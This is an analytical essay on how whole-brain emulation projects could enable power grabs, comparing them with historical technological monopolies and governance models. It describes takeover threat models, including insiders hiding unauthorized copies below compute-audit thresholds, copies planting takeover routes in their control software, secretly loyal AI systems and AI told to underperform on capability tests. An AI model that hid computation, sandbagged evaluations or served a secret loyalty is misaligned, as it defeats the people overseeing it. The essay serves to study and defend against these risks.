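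An AI has an advantage over an emulated person because its developers can choose its rules, train it to follow them and publish them so that others can test whether it does. A government could require emulated officials to pass a test of refusing unlawful orders, but if they failed, it would have to scan other people or try to change the officials' minds.

Whoever controls the files could get around both kinds of refusal. Forethought recommends strong security around AI models without safeguards, even against a company's own executives, because a plotter with such a model would not need to persuade one that has safeguards. Similarly, a plotter with the saved state of a willing person could run copies of that person instead of persuading others.

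## Project insiders who emulate themselves first

The staff of an emulation project have the easiest access to stored minds. In the insider scenario, they scan one of their own, run more copies than authorized, and use the copies to gain power before outsiders know that human emulation works. The copies would share the plotters' aims from the start, so nobody would have to threaten or persuade them.

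### From a lone upload to a loyal team

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described an early version of this danger, a "take-over by a transcending upload". An emulation makes itself smarter by running faster, adding computers or streamlining its own design, and the smarter version finds further improvements. If this happened suddenly, one emulation could far surpass everyone else, invent new technologies and deny other people the chance to follow. Bostrom classed this outcome as a "shriek", a future that achieves only a narrow part of what would be worth having, in this case whatever one selfish emulation wanted.

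Bostrom does not explain how the emulation escapes its makers' control, and he separately discusses a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The insider scenario combines these two cases because the makers and the emulation are on the same side.

Bostrom also assumed that emulation would come before human-level AI. That now looks unlikely, and an emulation that improved itself in a world that already had better AI might not gain a lead. The three ways of improving also look weak on present hardware. A copy could run about five times faster than a person, extra computers would give it more copies rather than a better mind, and nobody knows how to redesign a brain.

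Hanson (2008) argued in *Emulations Go Foom* that no project would get far enough ahead to take over the world. News of a working emulation would draw enormous investment to rival projects, and Hanson could not see the leader staying much more than a year ahead. A for-profit project would also choose people for their sanity and earning power. Hanson thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal" and noted that even twins fight.

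Shulman replied to Hanson that the leading project could copy its own engineers. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can turn thousands of experts into millions with the same aims, limited only by hardware. A chief executive who wanted loyalty might scan close friends or relatives. Shulman also thought such a project could stay secret for months, because people guard secrets better when they believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because many of its scientists sympathized with communism, but it kept its secrets from the Nazis more successfully.

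Shulman described the project's growth with a simple model. Let s be the researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

because the copies do the research. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. If savings get harder to find, so that e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last.

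Today's figures do not support a takeoff. All of Colossus 2 could do the office work of about 1,200 people, at about 55 times what a senior professional charges, while Shulman imagined a project that already employed thousands. Hanson added that a project's own copies are never free, because the project could have sold their time to someone else. A firm would care about losing that income, but a group that wanted power might gladly give it up.

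### Whom to emulate first

If the first emulated person might gain a large lead, it matters who that person is. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection process in *Uploading Brain into Computer* that draws on how the first American astronauts and the Human Genome Project's DNA donors were chosen. Volunteers aged 21 to 65 from around the world would complete an application and then a deliberately tedious set of tests. The finalists would live with each other and the research team for as long as the project's resources allowed. The process would exclude people with certain mental disorders or convictions for violent crime.

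Feygin and colleagues would also exclude the emulation project's staff and their relatives. The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from giving DNA because they might feel pressure to volunteer and their identities would be harder to protect. Feygin and colleagues add that a team could not stay objective while emulating a friend or co-worker. They do not discuss staff who might want power for themselves, but the rule would also make it harder for insiders to emulate themselves first.

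Another of their recommendations could have the opposite effect. They want the first emulated person to have experience in AI research, and would prefer to emulate a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one goes rogue. People with that background may well know the project's staff or have worked with them. Still, several different people could watch each other better than copies of one person could.

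Feygin and colleagues also look for someone who cares little about power, which makes sense, and who is passive and dislikes conflict, which is riskier. A passive person might never start a plot but might do what a plotter asked. Many of Milgram's volunteers seem to have obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. Living with the finalists would help the staff spot a bad candidate, but it would also give a plotter on the staff time to win over a finalist.

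### The colleague at the switch

Feygin and colleagues mostly assume that the donor survives, and plan to support that person for life. If the donor did survive, an insider could run copies of themselves without help. But present scanning methods kill the donor, so the insider would need at least one living accomplice to act as operator, loading the scan, starting the copies and keeping the machines running.

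The insider and the colleague may have agreed to share power, but the emulated insider cannot enforce the agreement. The colleague can pause or mislead the copies and reset any that object to new terms. The colleague can also use Shulman's staged tests to find out whether the copies plan a betrayal, but the insider cannot test the colleague this way.

A careful insider would foresee all this before agreeing to the scan. Those who went ahead would probably be dying, very confident in the colleague, or devoted to a cause. Devotion to a cause seems the most dangerous motive, because a devoted insider may not mind who holds the power as long as the cause wins.

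The colleague would also depend on the copies. If the copies maintain the software that starts and stops them, they might leave themselves a way to take it over, and a human who thinks at a fifth of their speed could easily miss it. The emulated insider could then regain power, much as in Bostrom's takeover.

Insiders could avoid a fatal scan by using someone else's mind. Once a project has stored its first volunteer's scan, an engineer with access could run extra copies of that person and try to win them over. The copies might refuse, or warn someone if they got the chance, but the engineer would stay alive and in control.

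### Hiding the scan and the copies

An early scan would be very hard to hide. According to the McGovern Institute, even mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI and a worldwide community of proofreaders. A human scan would need thousands of microscopes and staff and, by Schons's estimate, roughly $100 billion.

Even a large staff may include few people who could expose the plot. A technician who handles cubic-millimeter blocks of tissue cannot tell whose brain they come from. The people who approve the volunteer and preserve the brain would know, and so might anyone who wondered why a colleague had died. While the plant scans only one person a year, an insider would have to become the official volunteer or secretly take that volunteer's place. If the plant scanned hundreds of people a year, it could scan an insider without replacing anyone.

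Automation would further reduce the number of witnesses. If each person who could recognize an unauthorized scan had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly expose the plot, but there would be a 78% chance that nobody in a group of 50 would report it.

Running the copies is also conspicuous, at least while each one needs thousands of chips. Wong argues that power use and hardware purchases would expose a malicious emulation. This argument is strong for a group that has to build a new data center, but much weaker for people who already run one, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts for authorized work can draw the same amount for a plot.

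Wong also doubts that copies would make a bad person much more dangerous, because someone who lived through hundreds of years of accelerated time would get bored of plotting, and a hundred clones would not all understand calculus just because one had learned it. However, a one-year plot would last only five subjective years at the fastest speed now plausible, and an operator could replace bored copies with fresh ones. The operator could also teach calculus to one copy and duplicate that copy a hundred times.

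Copies that need less computing power would be easier to hide. Suppose nobody at a site the size of Colossus 2 investigates unexplained use of less than 1% of the chips, or about 11,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many unauthorized copies would fit within that limit.

| Chips per copy | Hardware for one copy | Power for one copy | Copies within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $640 million | 17 megawatts | None |
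| 1,000 | $32 million | 850 kilowatts | 11 |
| 33 | $1 million | 28 kilowatts | About 340 |

A few hundred copies might be enough to help a coup through its first days. To hide 250, an insider would need each copy to run on about 44 chips, roughly 450 times fewer than the present estimate. Alternatively, the site could grow 450-fold, which would take about five years if it kept doubling every seven months. Hanson estimates that the leading project would be about a year ahead, although a silent project may stay ahead longer because news of its success would attract money to its rivals. A sudden software improvement that reduces the chips needed per copy is therefore more likely than ordinary hardware growth to make the plot possible while the project is still ahead.

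The period of greatest danger would begin when insiders could hide enough copies to matter, and end when outsiders had emulations of their own or knew what to look for. If the first emulations are expensive and rivals catch up quickly, this period may never come. If researchers finish the science decades from now, when computing is abundant, it could begin the day the first emulation works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his debate with Hanson that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would probably also know how to make them smarter. The breakthrough that let insiders hide their copies might therefore also start the self-improvement that Bostrom feared.

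### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Besides openly loyal workforces, Forethought names two other risk factors for coups that use AI. One is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but serves someone else. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to build this into a prominent AI system unnoticed, but that it could become much easier once AI does most AI research. A chief executive could then order loyal AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until the military bought a system that had it.

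An emulation can have a secret loyalty that nobody built in, because the person scanned may already have had it. If a project unknowingly scanned a plotter's devoted friend or a spy, every copy would have the same loyalty.

Forethought recommends that auditors examine an AI model's internal workings, its training data and the code that trained it. But an emulated person's opinions come from a whole life, most of which nobody recorded. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model so inspectors can later check whether anyone has altered it. Inspectors could use the same method to check whether someone had edited an emulation's saved state since the scan, but not to learn whom the person was loyal to before it. Running copies would be harder to check this way because they change whenever they learn something.

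The other factor is exclusive access, where a few people control abilities that nobody else can match, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer leading AI projects, and expects access within each project to narrow. Executives might demand unmonitored access because it makes them more productive, and officials might demand it for national security. Employees would lose their access once AI had taken over their work.

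Emulation could narrow access in the same way. If a project's leaders replaced their engineers with copies of one trusted friend, few living people would know how many copies were running. The leaders might also hide what the copies could do. Forethought warns that leaders could tell a loyal AI to do badly on tests of its abilities. An emulated person could do the same by acting confused, and inspectors might believe the act because early emulations could well have real mental problems.

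### A lone insider, the project's leaders and a government

Ordinary internal controls work best against a lone insider, who has access but little authority and must deceive everyone except perhaps one accomplice. The project could put separate teams in charge of scanning, software and the running copies, require two people to approve any use of a stored mind, have several people review each code change, and refuse to scan its own staff. It could also use shared keys and keep a register of running copies. Forethought suggests that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have easy access, so even imperfect controls might stop most of them.

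The project's leaders can approve their own copies, explain away the records and dismiss people who ask questions. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat inside an AI project, so the most useful safeguards are those the leaders cannot switch off. Outside auditors could inspect the machines, an independent board could overrule the chief executive, and the law could protect employees who report abuses. If the project rents its computers, their owner can at least see how many chips the project uses and could cut off its access. The ban on scanning staff and their relatives would also need to cover close friends, given Shulman's point about whom a chief executive might choose.

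A government that took over the project would not need to hide its power use, and could keep auditors and journalists out by declaring the work secret. In the debate with Hanson, Shulman argued that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would nationalize a private project, and that leaving it alone was less likely than letting private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson thought firms and nations would adopt emulation as they adopt other technologies that cut costs, without treating it as a weapon. Shulman seems closer to the truth if the first copies are cheap enough to form a large workforce, but at today's prices a government would have less reason to hurry.

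Nationalization might stop a lone insider or a rogue executive, since governments can afford better security. But it could produce a more powerful insider. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the United States merges all advanced AI development into a single project in 2030 and appoints Nathan Reeves as director. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems build a secret loyalty to him into the army's new weapons. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. A director with emulated staff could do the same, though copies of people would probably need much longer to design an army's weapons.

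Forethought would avoid a single national project unless it was necessary to reduce other dangers, such as a race between developers or theft by foreign states. If a government created one anyway, Forethought would want courts and legislators from every major party to oversee it, and preferably allied countries too. No official should be able to direct the project alone, and several organizations should be able to sell access to what it produces. A government would have to accept these limits early, because a leader who already had a loyal workforce might ignore them. Between countries, Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the motives of whichever country was ahead.

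## A sole emulation project compared with earlier technological monopolies

A government that seized an emulation project, or a director who misused one, would be least constrained while no rival had a working emulation. Nobody can observe how long that would last, but powerful technologies and trades have been monopolized before. Four well-documented cases are the United States' sole possession of atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, the East India Company's rise to power in India, the company Celera's race to sequence the human genome before a public project did, and the Dutch firm ASML's monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips.

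The same questions apply to each monopoly. How long did it last, and what ended it? Did being ahead make it easier to get further ahead? Did the holder still need many people to cooperate willingly? Did the holder use the advantage to rule?

These four cases cannot give a probability. One of the four holders went on to govern, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with any true rate from about 0.6% to 81%. The sample is also not random, because the East India Company is famous for having come to rule, and a different choice of monopolies would give a different count. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also argues from historical cases and calls the result at best one argument among many.

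### How large the American atomic lead was

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. For most of that time the Americans had very few bombs. The official stockpile figures come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), and Gartner gives higher ones in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

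| Year | Bombs built (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |

The official series is probably the better guide, because its totals match its record of bombs built and retired. In 1948, for example, the stockpile started at 13 bombs, gained 43 new ones and lost 6 to retirement, which gives the listed total of 50. By that count, American factories built 166 of their first 179 bombs in 1948 and 1949.

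Very few people knew these numbers at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the government released its totals for the early years only in 1993. In a January 1949 speech quoted in the Federation's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, admitted that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making more. The overseers of an emulation project could be equally unaware of how many copies it was running.

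### Why the monopoly ended early

American officials badly overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman a memo, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which put the earliest possible Soviet bomb in mid-1950 and the most probable date in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, about 14 months after the memo. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, notes that CIA analysts were still giving the 1953 date three weeks after it.

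*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the mistake largely to uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the known high-grade ore, and the analysts assumed that a country without good ore could not build a bomb quickly. They had evidence against this from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. The analysts decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support such a program, and kept their forecast. But Soviet miners were already digging lower-grade ore in the Urals that was still usable.

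Someone judging a rival emulation project could easily make the same mistake. A rival with few electron microscopes might look ten years behind when it had actually switched to expansion microscopy. One with few chips might have found a way to distill its emulations.

The analysts also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project, although Soviet scientists had advantages that the Americans had lacked, including German specialists, published American research, spies and, as Steury stresses, the certainty that a bomb could work. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. Without spying, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years, so espionage probably shortened it by a fifth to a third.

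The United States learned quickly that it had lost its nuclear monopoly. On September 3, 1949, a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test on its filters. This was the 112th alert from a detection network that had begun routine work that spring, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. A rival's first emulation would release no radioactive dust, so a project could lose its monopoly without knowing it. The rival might well keep its success secret, as Stalin's government did with its test because it did not want the Americans to speed up their own program.

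### Why the United States did not attack while it could

Some American officers wanted to go to war with the Soviet Union before it could strike with atomic bombs of its own. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons. In 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States rethink what counted as aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with the paragraphs on this recommendation in brackets, and left the decision to Truman.

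Two of the most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. That September, Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators, the Wanganui Chronicle reported in *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950).

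One reason for restraint was that an attack would probably have failed. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), Harmon, Rice and colleagues assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. Assuming every bomb reached its target, they expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender. They thought most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight, and that Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into Western Europe.

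*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly for the same reason. It also objected on moral grounds that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and would make it harder to build a stable world afterwards. It added that the United States was not prepared even to threaten the Soviet Union with its atomic superiority to get better agreements.

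People still disagree about whether the United States could have gone further. A commenter in *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks it probably had a decisive advantage, enough to stop the Soviet program, and chose not to use it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who supported preventive war, apparently thought so too. The Harmon committee's estimates count against this view, at least for a war fought with bombs alone. Stopping the Soviet program would also have required knowing where it was and how advanced it was, and in 1947 American analysts believed it had at most a small pilot reactor. Nobody threatened the Soviet Union over the program, so it is unknown whether a threat alone would have worked.

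The mistaken forecast may have helped keep the peace. Leaders who expect five more years of monopoly have less reason to attack than leaders who expect 14 months, so better intelligence in 1948 might have strengthened the case for war. Likewise, an emulation project could be more dangerous if its leaders knew exactly when rivals would catch up than if they felt safe.

In this case the pressure for war came from subordinates, and the president refused. If obedient copies had replaced Truman's generals, he would have heard fewer arguments for attacking, but a president who wanted to attack would also have heard fewer objections. Either way, the outcome would have depended even more on the president's character.

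### A private company that governed India

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. It was mainly a trading business until 1757, when its army won the Battle of Plassey and gained control of Bengal, a rich province in northeastern India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

From then on, the Company's lead kept growing, because taxes paid for soldiers, who won more land to tax. The Company eventually employed more than 250,000 fighting men, according to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*. Lumen Learning's *British India* says that it annexed some states outright and signed treaties with others, whose rulers accepted its supremacy in return for limited control over their own affairs.

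The East India Company's advantages lay more in its finances and organization than in its technology. It had no secret technology, and several Indian states had good artillery and hired European officers. Its history is therefore better evidence about how a firm can turn income into political power than about how long a technical lead lasts.

Shareholders in London owned the East India Company, but letters to India took months by sea, so officials there could begin a war before London could object. The shareholders were like the owners of an emulation project, and the officials in India were often like its operators.

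Parliament could have stopped the Company at any time, but it profited from the conquests. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned Company shares. Cartwright's *Fall of the East India Company* describes a series of acts that restricted the Company over many decades, amid allegations of corruption.

The Company's rule ended after its own soldiers rebelled. In May 1857, Indian troops mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi, and Lumen Learning's *The British Raj* describes how the revolt spread to other garrisons and to civilians. History Hit's *What Brought Down the East India Company?* puts the deaths at 800,000 Indians and 6,000 Europeans. British forces won, but in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown, and Britain ruled India until 1947.

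The East India Company had three separate armies, and most of the mutineers of 1857 belonged to the one in Bengal. Few soldiers in the Madras and Bombay armies joined them, which helped the British win. An army of emulations copied from one saved state would have no such divisions.

### Celera and the public genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years and sell access to the data.

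A rule on releasing data stopped Celera from gaining a monopoly on the human genome sequence. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, the public laboratories put each new stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters online, within a day if possible. Nobody could then charge much for that stretch, and patenting it became harder. The rule also helped Celera, which used the public data when it assembled its own version of the genome.

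Competition also sped up the public project. The Wellcome Trust announced a large increase in funding within days of Venter's plan, and the public laboratories brought forward their deadline for a rough draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in 2003, and in 2005 Celera decided to give its data away. The Wellcome Trust's funding increase supports Hanson's expectation that news of a working emulation would draw money to rival projects.

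The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were in the public data from the start. She found that even though Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted two years at most, they reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

Perkin-Elmer sold sequencing machines to both sides in the race to sequence the human genome. A company that made the best brain scanners could similarly profit from a race between emulation projects, even without joining it.

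A rule like the Bermuda Principles could work well for the functional model but would be a bad rule for scans of particular people. Publishing human DNA gave nobody power over anyone else, but anyone with enough computers could use a published scan to run that person as a captive.

### ASML and the governments that control its sales

ASML is the only company that sells machines for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Makers of the best AI chips need these machines for their finest patterns. ASML shipped an early version in 2010, so its monopoly has lasted far longer than the American monopoly on atomic weapons. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Zeiss, which also built the 61-beam electron microscopes, makes the mirrors that direct the light.

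ASML's machines are hard to copy because much of the knowledge needed to build them is spread among its engineers and thousands of suppliers. Someone who stole every drawing would still have to learn how to make the mirrors. But skilled people who leave can take some of that knowledge with them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. The prototype could produce the necessary light but had not yet made working chips.

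Governments have gained more political leverage from ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines than the company has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling the machines to China since 2019. The United States also has some legal power over these sales, because ASML develops and builds the machines' light source in California. ASML loses the sales, and its executives have publicly criticized some of the restrictions.

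ASML keeps some power over machines it has already sold. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A maker of emulation chips with the same ability could stop copies running on chips that others owned. Whoever controlled the maker, including its home government, could then have some control over every chip owner's workforce.

### The cases side by side

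The last row of the table comes from arguments about a technology that does not exist, while the others describe events.

| Holder | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did the lead feed on itself? | Did the holder need many willing people? | Did the holder use it to rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (atomic bomb) | Four years | A Soviet bomb, which spies helped to bring sooner | No; bombs did not help to build better bombs | Yes: scientists, factory workers and armed forces | No; it rejected preventive war |
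| East India Company | About a century as a ruler, 1757 to 1858 | A mutiny, then state takeover | Yes: taxes paid for soldiers, who won more taxable land | Yes: over 250,000 fighting men, as well as officials and allied rulers | Yes |
| Celera (parts of the genome) | Two years at most for any gene | Public release of the same data | Hardly | Some: skilled staff and paying customers | No |
| ASML | Since 2010 | Still in place; China has a prototype | Partly: sales pay for the next machine | Yes: engineers, suppliers and customers | No; governments use it as leverage |
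| **Sole emulation project (argued, not observed)** | Perhaps one to several years | Leak, rival discovery or state takeover | Little at today's prices; possibly a lot if copies become cheap | Yes at first, but fewer as copies and robots replace them | Unknown; it depends on who controls the copies |

### Leaks and state takeover

The comparison is most useful for judging the risk of leaks. The United States failed to keep its bomb designs secret despite guarding them as closely as it could, and former ASML employees have helped a competitor. A leak would hurt an emulation project even more, because a thief would need only chips to run a stolen emulation, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after stealing the bomb designs.

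A leak might not make the world safer. Burr argues that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. The bomb also prompted a US plan to greatly increase military spending. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, had already failed.

State control is also common among these monopolies. The American government owned the bomb from the start, Parliament took over the Company, and the Dutch government decides where ASML may sell. Celera stayed private, but publicly funded laboratories ended its control over the data. The pattern fits Shulman's view that a government would nationalize an emulation project. In the same debate, the economist James Miller predicted that governments would spend trillions on emulation once they could see it coming. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would both take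 great risks to win, even though both would prefer to go slowly.

A project might try to stay hidden for that reason. Shulman, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, imagines one that uses an existing company to sell software written by its copies, without revealing who wrote it. It might also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for computer time, and persuade them with promises, threats or blackmail, but it would soon run out of people to ask if each copy needed $640 million of hardware.

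The history of the East India Company suggests that governments can't be counted on to take over a monopoly quickly. Parliament took a century to replace the Company, partly because the state shared in its profits. A government that collected large taxes on emulated labor might be just as slow. For now, copies cost far more than they could earn, so there would be little to tax. Nationalization is also a weak safeguard for the people under a monopoly's control. After the Crown took over the Company's territories and army, the Indians it ruled still had no vote.

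### Workers who can be copied

All four monopoly holders depended on people they could not duplicate. The East India Company might have survived the 1857 rebellion if it could have replaced its mutinous regiments with copies of loyal ones. At 20,000 H100-equivalent chips each, 250,000 emulated soldiers would need five billion chips, 125 times the present world stock. At 33 chips each, they would need about 8 million, a fifth of the stock. The soldiers would also need robot bodies, and people to build and repair them. The historical cases are therefore a fair guide to an emulation project only until it can run each copy on few chips and has capable robots.

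The other important difference is that emulated researchers could work on emulation itself, whereas atomic bombs and ASML's machines cannot design their successors. *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists the possibility that emulations would extend the frontrunner's lead. Shulman thinks a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the others, which the United States could not do during its four-year atomic monopoly.

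A short lead in emulation could become a large lead in technology. Suppose a rival gets its first emulation L years after the leader, and the leader's copies multiply its research speed by r in the meantime. By then the leader has done r × L years' worth of ordinary research. If L = 1 and r = 10, the rival starts ten years of work behind. If the rival's copies then speed up its research just as much, it reaches each milestone one year after the leader, but the leader may have far better technology throughout that year.

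Hanson doubted that r would be large, since a project that is good at making emulations is not necessarily good at making them cheaper. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed, so the leader's profits would not give it a financial advantage. Shulman replied that the leader would make much more progress than its rivals with the same money, because only the leader could spend it on emulated researchers. He also thought lenders might be unable to rely on the law, since a borrower that became powerful enough could refuse to repay them.

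At today's prices, Hanson and Miller's argument is stronger. Emulated researchers would cost so much more than people or AI that they would barely speed up a project's research, so r would be close to 1, as it was for the atomic bomb. Shulman's argument becomes much stronger if a copy costs less than a human researcher and does work that AI cannot. The project could then spend its copies' earnings on more copies, much as the East India Company spent the taxes it collected on soldiers, and each round of reinvestment might take months instead of decades.

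## Who should own the infrastructure

Owners who already control a large emulated workforce will have little reason to accept new limits, so anyone who wants them has to settle ownership early. Six arrangements could apply to emulation: an international agency, a consortium of states, a regulated utility, a company bound to a mission, open development, and competition between several projects. Governments and companies have tried or proposed versions of all six for other technologies.

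Each arrangement faces the same four threats. The host country's government could seize the machines. The managers could stop answering to the people they work for. The largest member could dominate the others. An outsider could ignore the rules and build its own emulations.

### An international agency

In March 1946, a group of American consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that the United Nations own the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Under their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a new agency would run every uranium and thorium mine, every refinery and every reactor that could make material for bombs. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations, using safer material leased from the agency.

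The consultants did not think inspection alone would work, because if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was really for. Allowing only the agency to mine uranium would avoid this problem, since any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. They also wanted the agency to do its own research, so that its inspectors would understand new methods as well as the people they were checking did.

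The same rule could work for brain scanning. If only an agency could scan human brains, any other plant with thousands of microscopes would be an obvious violation. The rule would work less well for computers, because a data center that runs a forbidden copy looks much like one that runs ordinary AI. Unless the agency took over most of the AI industry, it would have to search lawful data centers for unlawful work, the kind of inspection the consultants distrusted.

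The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed guarding against seizure by spreading the international atomic agency's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. This approach protects less well against the theft of files than against the seizure of reactors. A country that seized a data center might also gain the minds stored there, and could then start more copies on any other computers it controlled.

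The plan never took effect. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto for the great powers. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything important. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only leverage was the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

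The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite problem, because it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months while the Soviet Union kept its veto over enforcement. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a grave threat. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years.

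Emulation has one advantage over atomic energy here, because nobody has a monopoly to give up yet. But by 1946 governments had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and they may see no comparable evidence about emulation until someone already has a workforce of copies.

### A consortium with weighted votes

Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, succeeded partly because it let its strongest member keep most control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system that served only rich countries. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and several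 European countries.

Members' votes depended on how much they expected to use the network, which gave the United States 60.1%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For a few subjects, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

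Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and its network covered every inhabited continent by 1969. American control then weakened, as both sides had expected. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, and the American company that managed the system later had to hand over the job. Competition from regional satellites and fiber-optic cables eventually made Intelsat less useful. By the time its members privatized it in 2001, the Cold War was over and the United States had less reason to support it.

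Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them, with the rest set aside for other countries and investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

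The second condition would matter more at the start. While only the founders held shares, the United States would have 52 of every 67, or 78% of the votes. It could reach two-thirds alone, but would still need five other founders to agree.

An emulation consortium could use similar rules, but it should not tie votes to use as Intelsat did, because a member could then gain votes by running more copies.

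Forethought also proposes placing half the data centers outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding member a way to shut them all down. These measures would help if the American government seized the consortium's machines, but much less if it already had a complete copy of the files, since American companies own most of the world's AI chips. To discourage outside rivals, the members would refuse AI-related trade with countries that kept training their own advanced models.

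The United States might accept such terms because it depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. It needs Dutch machines to make the best chips, and an emulation project might also need German microscopes. Military uses would be a bigger obstacle. Intelsat's members kept separate satellites for their armed forces. If every member of an emulation consortium kept separate emulations for military use, the consortium would control very little.

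### A utility with separate owners

A country could instead regulate emulation like electricity or telephone service. One company would own the scanners, another the software and stored minds, and a third the computers. The law would stop them from buying each other, and a regulator would set their prices and decide whom they must serve.

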